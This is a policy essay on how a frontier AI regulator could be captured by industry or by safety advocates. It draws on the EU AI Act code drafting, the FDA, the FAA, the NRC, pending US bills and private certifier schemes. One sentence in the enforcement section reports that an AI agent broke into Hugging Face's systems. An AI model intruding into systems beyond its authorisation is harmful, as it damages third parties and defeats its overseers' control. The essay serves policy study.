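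The drafters also had a possible legal reason for the change. The AI Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, so discrimination may not qualify because much simpler systems can also discriminate. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) rejects this reading because the Act points to international approaches that count bias and discrimination among the risks. Members of the European Parliament accused the drafters of rewriting the law in a "dangerous, undemocratic move", according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025).

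The final text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, makes four risks mandatory: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. These are close to what safety advocates worry about most, and Bengio was one of the chairs, but the drafting history suggests that the advocates hadn't captured the Code. The chairs had put discrimination in the first draft, and the companies wanted it out. The chairs also gave up the fixed security standard, which would have made it harder to steal a dangerous model.

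Independent groups had mixed views of the code. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thought the third draft "considerably diluted" since the first, though it welcomed changes that made outside assessment harder to avoid. In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), WITNESS found the final version more balanced than earlier drafts but complained that the private sector's interests had come first. At most, industry's influence on the code looks like what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture.

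Companies had leverage because officials wanted them to sign the Code. Meta announced in February 2025 that it would not sign, months before the text was final. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that the Commission gave such threats too much weight, since it could have made the Code official without any signatures, and the Act binds companies that don't sign. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI as signatories, while Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta's refusal suggests that it did not see the Code as protection from competitors.

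### Enforcement and delay

Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the AI Office had 145 staff when its new powers took effect, including 38 on the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The safety chapter's drafters had asked for 100 people on the safety team alone. A small staff has to rely more on what companies choose to tell it, even though the Office can now demand documents.

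A few days earlier, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. An association of small European technology firms complained that Europe had met the incident with "silence". A Commission official said the Office would seek a "constructive dialogue" with developers. Seeking dialogue could mean the Office is reluctant to use its powers, or it could be the normal first stage of enforcement. The Commission's early cases against online platforms under another law, the Digital Services Act, produced no fines in their first year, so a lack of early fines would not show capture.

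Some of the pressure comes from the US government, which can achieve things for its companies that a lobbyist cannot. It wrote to the Commission in April 2025 to object to the draft Code. In July 2026, after the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a competition law, President Trump threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price".

The best-known delay to the AI Act concerns the rules for high-risk uses of AI. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone these from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, because technical standards were not ready. LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights* compares the Commission's wider package of changes with the positions of large technology companies to show the companies' influence. But unfinished standards are a plausible reason for delay, and the rules for general-purpose AI kept their August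 date. The package also adds a ban, starting on 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

### The FDA

People who want AI developers to obtain approval before release often cite the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a company may sell a new medicine. AI Now convened experts to study what AI policy could learn from the FDA. They concluded that its strength comes from controlling access to the market, because even a very large company must satisfy it before earning anything from a new medicine.

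Companies have paid for much of the FDA's work since 1992, when Congress let the agency charge for reviewing new drugs. The fee is now more than $4 million per application, whether or not the FDA approves the drug. AI Now cites a 2022 estimate that fees fund 65 per cent of the agency's work. That figure fits the human drugs programme, but fees make up a little under half of the agency's whole budget.

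In return for the fees companies pay, the FDA commits to deadlines for its reviews but not to approvals. Every five years it negotiates with industry over how it will spend the money and how fast it will work, and Congress then renews the program. AI Now objects that this makes the agency answerable to the companies it reviews, and that the agency meets with them far more often than with the public.

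The deadlines did speed up approvals. The US Government Accountability Office found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001. But Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed some of the data. If the finding is right, faster approvals harmed some patients while helping others get good drugs sooner.

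Fear of blame pushes the FDA the other way, toward caution. When it approves a dangerous drug, the victims can be identified and Congress holds hearings, but people who die waiting for a good drug seldom know that it could have saved them. The economist Milton Friedman popularised this argument, and the agency's history supports it. Frances Kelsey, the reviewer who kept the sedative thalidomide off the US market while it was causing birth defects abroad, received a medal from President Kennedy. The imbalance can shift when patients know what they are waiting for. In the late 1980s, AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters, and the agency created faster routes to approval.

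An AI regulator might face the same imbalance, but large developers could publicise a delay to millions of customers. The analogy is weaker on what the agency would approve. A drug company seeks approval for a particular product and use, whereas a general-purpose model has many uses, and its danger depends partly on who uses it and how. AI Now also points out that many companies build AI only for themselves, so a regulator may have no sale to block. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, US judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, so a new AI agency would be easier to challenge in court than the FDA was for most of its recent history.

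### The FAA

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told a Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that advanced AI models, like cars and aircraft, should have to pass safety tests before release. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs, but it has never had enough engineers to check everything itself, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to do part of the work on its behalf.

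Under a system that the FAA introduced in 2005, Boeing selected and managed these employees. By the time of the 737 MAX, fewer than 50 FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 of them. Boeing paid their salaries and decided their promotions, although they were legally supposed to represent the FAA.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not know. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge it properly.

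Investigators for the House Transportation Committee reported in 2020 that Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA had failed to pass on important information. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. The investigators also found cases in which FAA managers overruled their own engineers after Boeing objected. But an expert committee set up by the Transportation Department judged the delegation system effective overall and found that the FAA had followed its procedures. That second finding suggests that the procedures themselves were part of the problem.

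Congress kept delegation but tightened it in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each employee a manufacturer selects to do the FAA's work, and must review new safety-critical features itself before it delegates work on them. The law also requires manufacturers to disclose systems like MCAS and penalises supervisors who pressure these employees. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume some final safety sign-offs on new aircraft, which the agency had taken back after the crashes and later production faults.

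AI regulators are likely to delegate even more, because developers know much more about the newest models than regulators do. Under the EU Code, developers assess their own models and also appoint the outside evaluators. In aviation, engineers broadly agree on how to test a wing, a design stays in service for decades, and investigators can usually establish why a plane crashed. An AI developer, by contrast, may release a new model within months, and experts still disagree about which tests would reveal a dangerous one.

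### The NRC

Opponents of AI regulation prefer to cite the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) as a warning. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Andreessen blames excessive precaution for holding back nuclear power. Some supporters of regulation instead treat nuclear regulation as a model. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that AI developers, like the operators of nuclear plants, should have to show that their systems are safe.

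The predecessor of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Critics thought it was too lenient with the industry it was trying to build, and in 1974 Congress split it up. Promotion went to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department, and safety regulation went to the new NRC.

Critics of the NRC say that this gave it an incentive to refuse applications and none to approve them. It would be blamed for an accident but got no credit for clean electricity. It also billed applicants by the hour, recently at about $300, so the applicant rather than the agency paid for a slow review. NuScale, which designs small reactors, says it spent more than $500 million preparing its design for approval.

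The NRC was not the only obstacle to building new reactors. Between 2012 and 2018 it authorised 14 large ones, but utilities finished only two, at Vogtle in Georgia. Cheap natural gas and high construction costs stopped most of the others. Strict rules can also raise construction costs, so this doesn't prove that the NRC's reviews were efficient.

The NRC has not always been strict. In 2001 it let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio delay a safety inspection, and workers later found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid. The agency's inspector general concluded that the NRC had allowed the delay largely to save the owner money. Barack Obama, campaigning for president in 2007, called the NRC a captive of the industry it regulated.

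Recent reforms push the NRC to work faster. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 cut hourly fees for advanced reactors and required the agency to rewrite its mission so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to finish overhauling its rules by November 2026. A month later he dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, which made the agency's independence from the White House look less secure.

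The comparison between nuclear power and AI has limits. A reactor stays in one place and needs fuel that governments can track, while anyone can copy a model once its weights are public. Nuclear companies also struggled to find buyers even when they had a licence. Leading AI companies have plenty of customers and money, so they are better placed to fight a slow regulator.

### Fees, delegation and divided missions

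Industry fees pay for much of the FDA's work and nearly all of the NRC's, yet critics usually accuse the FDA of being too close to industry and the NRC of being too slow. How the agencies charge helps explain the difference. The FDA's fees came with deadlines, which encouraged speed, while the NRC billed by the hour and so had no reason to hurry. Being blamed for visible disasters made both agencies more cautious.

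The FAA delegated checks of Boeing's work to people whose careers depended on Boeing, which favoured leniency. Officials' fear of blame did little to counter this when they did not know what they were approving.

The AI Office's need for signatures, its small staff and its place within the Commission all favour leniency. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said in February 2025 that she wanted Europe to be "one of the leading AI continents", and the Office has teams that promote AI as well as teams that regulate it. The Atomic Energy Commission similarly promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up.

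## Proposed safeguards and what each would prevent

### Three proposals in Congress

In December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals for a frontier AI regulator. All three would place it in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes how the proposals differ on testing and release.

| Proposal | Who tests models | Control over release |
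|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | Government can block dangerous models but sets no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block release |

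The SAFE draft protects against industry influence mainly by having the government do the testing. "No industry gets to police itself," Jacobs argued (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Under the other two proposals, a company that wanted lenient treatment could try to influence its verifier as well as the government.

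None of the three would override stronger state laws. This gives some protection against industry capture, because California could keep strict rules even if companies had weakened the federal ones. It would not protect against a regulator that safety advocates had made too strict, because a state cannot exempt a company from federal law.

Safety advocates would have the most to gain from capturing the regulator in the SAFE draft. The federal testing centre could hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", and could in effect forbid fully automated AI research. People who expect AI to escape human control may think this the most important power in any of the bills, while critics of the safety movement may think it the most dangerous. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, but the Commerce Secretary, a political appointee, could issue emergency orders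 almost immediately, and so could for a time stop a model before evaluators were in place to test it.

An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act, from June, authorised $100 million a year for three years for the testing centre, plus licence fees from verifiers, Roll Call reported. The FDA depends on fees from the companies it reviews. Public money avoids that dependence, but Congress can withhold it, which gives legislators leverage over the agency.

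The July version created an Under Secretary for AI Security, to be appointed by the Commerce Secretary, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). This official would license the verifiers and write rules on only a few subjects, such as minimum requirements for developers' safety plans. Limiting the rules to these subjects guards against the drift in Ball's story about teachers' unions and AI tutors. But the bill did little to set up the office, according to *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, and an office without enough staff would have to trust what verifiers and developers told it.

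*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) proposes a much broader agency, which would enforce safety testing, promote competition and protect personal data. It argues that frontier developers rely on cloud computing, search engines and data markets that Congress never properly regulated, so rules for a handful of developers would miss much of the harm. By Thierer and Chilson's reasoning about single-industry agencies, this agency should be harder to capture than a frontier AI office. Privacy campaigners and small competitors would watch it as closely as the large developers would. But its broader mandate would also give a teachers' union more lawful grounds to ask for action against AI tutors.

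Ramzanali and Lenhart also point to what the government does without an agency. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. Outsiders are unlikely to find out who influenced such a decision.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The federal testing centre has access to models only under voluntary agreements, and Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that it is therefore not independent of the industry. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called independent monitors inside the companies one of the most promising ideas. The SAFE draft would send government staff into companies to test models before internal use and before release. This would prevent developers from choosing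 what the regulator sees, or at least make it much harder.

The government would pay and promote these evaluators, unlike the Boeing employees who checked aircraft for the FAA. But they would still spend their working days with the people they were checking, as bank supervisors have long done. After the 2008 crisis, the finance professor David Beim interviewed staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which kept examiners inside large banks, and found a culture of deference. One employee told him they had seen capture set in within three weeks. The NRC moves its resident inspectors between nuclear plants to limit this problem, but AI evaluators could rotate among only about five frontier developers.

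Evaluators may also hope for a job at the company they evaluate. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) recommends stable careers, scholarships in return for government service, and conflict-of-interest rules to make evaluation a profession in its own right instead of a step toward a job at a frontier company.

Few people can do the work, so if the agency turned away anyone who had recently worked for a developer, many of the remaining candidates would come from universities and safety non-profits. A rule that covers only developers could therefore make capture by safety advocates more likely. The ban on financial interests in SB 1047 had the same gap. Congress could apply the rule to former employees of advocacy groups too, but that would shrink the pool of candidates further.

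### What *Trump v. Slaughter* leaves

Conflict rules do not stop a president from dismissing a regulator's head. Congress used to guard against this by creating commissions whose members a president could remove only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. The U.S. Supreme Court ended that protection for most regulators in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). President Trump had fired two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2025, telling them that their service did not fit his administration's priorities, and the Court ruled for him 6–3. The FTC writes binding rules, investigates businesses and sues them, and the majority held that a president must be able to remove officials who exercise such executive power at will. The same rule would almost certainly apply to a regulator with power to block AI models.

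The Court did not define the limits of executive power, and Jones Day's *SCOTUS* (2026) points out that the ruling left open whether Congress can still protect lower-ranking officers and civil servants from dismissal. An AI agency's testers might therefore be harder to dismiss than its head. Congress probably cannot avoid the ruling by having the Federal Reserve regulate AI. The Fed's governors kept their protection in a companion case, but the Court said there that Congress may not assign the Fed regulatory powers with little connection to monetary policy.

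Congress can still require Senate confirmation of the agency's head and order the agency to publish its test results and the reasons for its decisions. A duty to publish would have made it harder for the White House to stop the federal testing centre from doing so.

The majority also doubted that independence produces expert government, and warned that it often means "increased subservience to congressional direction". Ball's story about the teachers' unions depends on this kind of subservience. A president who can overrule such an office might protect the public from the unions but leave it more exposed to the president's friends.

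### Private certifiers

Ball's own alternative keeps the government at one remove from developers. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposed a system that works as follows:

1. A legislature authorises a public body to license private certifiers that have technical expertise and are independent of the industry.
2. A developer decides whether to seek a certificate. If it does, it must meet the certifier's safety and security standards and accept regular audits.
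3. The certificate protects the developer from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing its model, unless the developer was reckless or deceitful.
4. The public body reviews the certifiers and can revoke the licence of one that ignores violations.

Letting developers choose among certifiers, or go without a certificate, is a strong safeguard against a takeover by safety advocates. If advocates ran a certifier and demanded far more than the public wanted, developers could leave it. But developers could just as easily leave a certifier for being properly strict.

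Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that the government set the outcomes it wants and require companies to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would suspend those that missed the target. A lenient regulator would therefore lose its licence, provided that the government could measure the outcome. That is feasible for self-driving car accidents, which are common enough to count. It is much harder for an AI-assisted pandemic, because even a careless regulator might go ten years without one.

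An experiment in Gujarat, India, shows how much the choice of auditor can matter. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) studied industrial plants that had to hire private firms to measure their pollution. The auditors regularly reported readings just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. The assigned auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants polluted less.

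A government could assign AI certifiers in the same way. Developers could then no longer leave a certifier with extreme views, and that option was the plan's protection against safety advocates. The government would also learn less from repeat measurements, because experts disagree about which tests reveal a dangerous model.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent than a market of private verifiers while there are roughly five frontier labs. Supporters of private verifiers reply, in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, that adequate tests do not exist yet and somebody has to develop them quickly. That is a reason to fund research by several groups, but it does not require letting developers choose which group examines them.

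### Ball and the charge of capture

Ball's 2025 plan let developers decide whether to be audited. By 2026, in a New York Times article with Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, he was calling on Congress to require audits of developers' safety claims by independent expert bodies under government oversight. The Foundation for American Innovation, where Ball works, also supported the July FRONTIER Act, which combined licensed verifiers with compulsory outside audits for large developers. But in a 2026 exchange with readers of Hyperdimensional, Ball gave reasons for doubting most existential risk from AI, though he made an exception for engineered diseases.

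The Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat* accuses Ball and Buchanan of selling regulatory capture on behalf of Anthropic. It points out that Buchanan advises the company, which the New York Times article disclosed. It also argues that audits impose fixed costs that Anthropic can bear and a start-up of seven engineers cannot. Buchanan's role is a good reason to read the proposal carefully, but The Dossier offers no evidence that Anthropic wrote it. The cost argument depends on which companies the audits cover, and under the July bill the start-up would have faced them only if it had become a large frontier developer.

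The Dossier is more persuasive about staffing. It argues that nearly everyone qualified to audit a frontier model works for the developers or for universities and think tanks that the developers fund. Demand for auditors is about to grow. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. Illinois will also require independent audits.

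### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a single industry-funded body in July 2026. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Amodei preferred a federal agency that could block releases from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

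In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis expects industry to provide most of the money, because the proposed body would need to pay for large-scale computing and compete for the best engineers. Its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community, but he does not say who would appoint them. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis' FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) assumes AI companies would have seats too.

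The body would design the tests, at first in consultation with developers, and run the national security tests with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories. Later it would write tests that developers had not seen, so that developers could not train models to pass them. It would also decide which models count as frontier models and exempt the rest.

At first, companies would share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, so any developer could refuse access. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. A developer could still use a model internally without submitting it, which matters if the most capable systems spend months doing research inside the company. The SAFE draft covers internal use.

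An industry-funded body with these powers would come close to giving the industry the control over entry that Stigler thought most industries wanted. It could set the tests to suit its largest funders. Hassabis suggests it could also coordinate a slowdown among frontier developers if the danger required one. In another industry, an agreement among leading firms to produce less would look like a cartel. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump privately that a national AI regulator was a mistake.

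One of the five questions Nguyen and colleagues raise about such a body is whether it would be independent. They compare it to credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers of the securities they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 crisis. The comparison fits competing verifiers better than Hassabis's plan, because an issuer could switch to a more generous agency, while a developer under his plan would have only one body to deal with. But if five companies supply most of that body's budget, each can do a lot of damage by threatening to withdraw. FINRA's rules give public members a majority on its board, but critics still worry that those members acquire conflicts of interest over time.

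Their other four questions concern secrecy, legitimacy, access and measurement. Test results may be national secrets, so the body could become an extension of the intelligence agencies. Foreign governments may not trust an American body that companies pay for, and the public may not trust one that ignores jobs and privacy. Companies now grant access one release at a time and can stop doing so. There is also no agreed science of testing, so a confidently worded certificate could mislead people even if nobody had influenced it.

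One proposed remedy would split the work three ways. Only non-industry money would pay for the standards that define "safe", companies would pay for shared testing tools, and public-interest institutions would evaluate the models. Developers would also commit money and access together for several years, including access to unreleased systems, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

This would close the most obvious route for industry influence, but it is hard to find funders or institutions without a stake in the argument. Nguyen and colleagues suggest institutions such as the research group RAND and the Center for Democracy and Technology for the evaluations. Politico reported in 2023 that RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, the funder linked to effective altruism, and the Center has long taken money from technology companies. Pairing them might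 balance the two influences, but it would not remove either.

### The Treasury's version

Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar one, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The SEC would supervise the new body under that plan, according to Bloomberg. Fortune notes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis hoped to have his own proposed body running by the end of the year.

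The Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis writes in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026) that by September the Treasury wanted the body to report to one of its own officials. One person would then supervise it instead of a commission, a change that would probably need a new law. Trump had written that week that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". On 2 December Ramzanali and Lenhart still listed a FINRA for AI among the ideas that people had floated, so the Treasury's version remains a proposal.

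Making an AI regulator private would not shield it from presidential influence. Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that federal courts have tied FINRA's legitimacy to the SEC's supervision, and since *Slaughter* the president can presumably dismiss the SEC's commissioners. A private AI regulator with binding powers would need a similar supervisor.

### Accounting standards

Gadinis cites accounting as a way around this. In 1973 the profession set up a committee in London to write international accounting standards, and for 25 years it was what he calls a "club". The SEC refused to recognise the committee's standards until the committee changed. In 2001 a reform cut the standard-setting board's ties to the industry that paid for it. Members became full-time, gave up their posts at accounting firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 securities regulators from several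 jurisdictions gained a veto over who sits on the board, but no say in the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

A similar board for AI would write the requirements for frontier developers, and independent auditors would check compliance. Companies could pay for the board without choosing its members, and no single president could dismiss those members. Safety advocates could still win over the board by supplying its experts, but regulators could veto an unbalanced list of members.

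These reforms did not protect the accounting board from political pressure. In October 2008, seven years after it became independent, European governments pressed it to relax its rules on how banks valued their assets. It gave way within days and skipped its normal consultation. Good standards also do little if the auditors are weak. Arthur Andersen earned more from consulting for the energy company Enron in 2000 than from auditing it, and approved accounts that hid huge debts. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a public board, under the SEC, to inspect auditors. A private board writes US accounting standards, but the SEC has the final say because it decides whether American companies may rely on that board.
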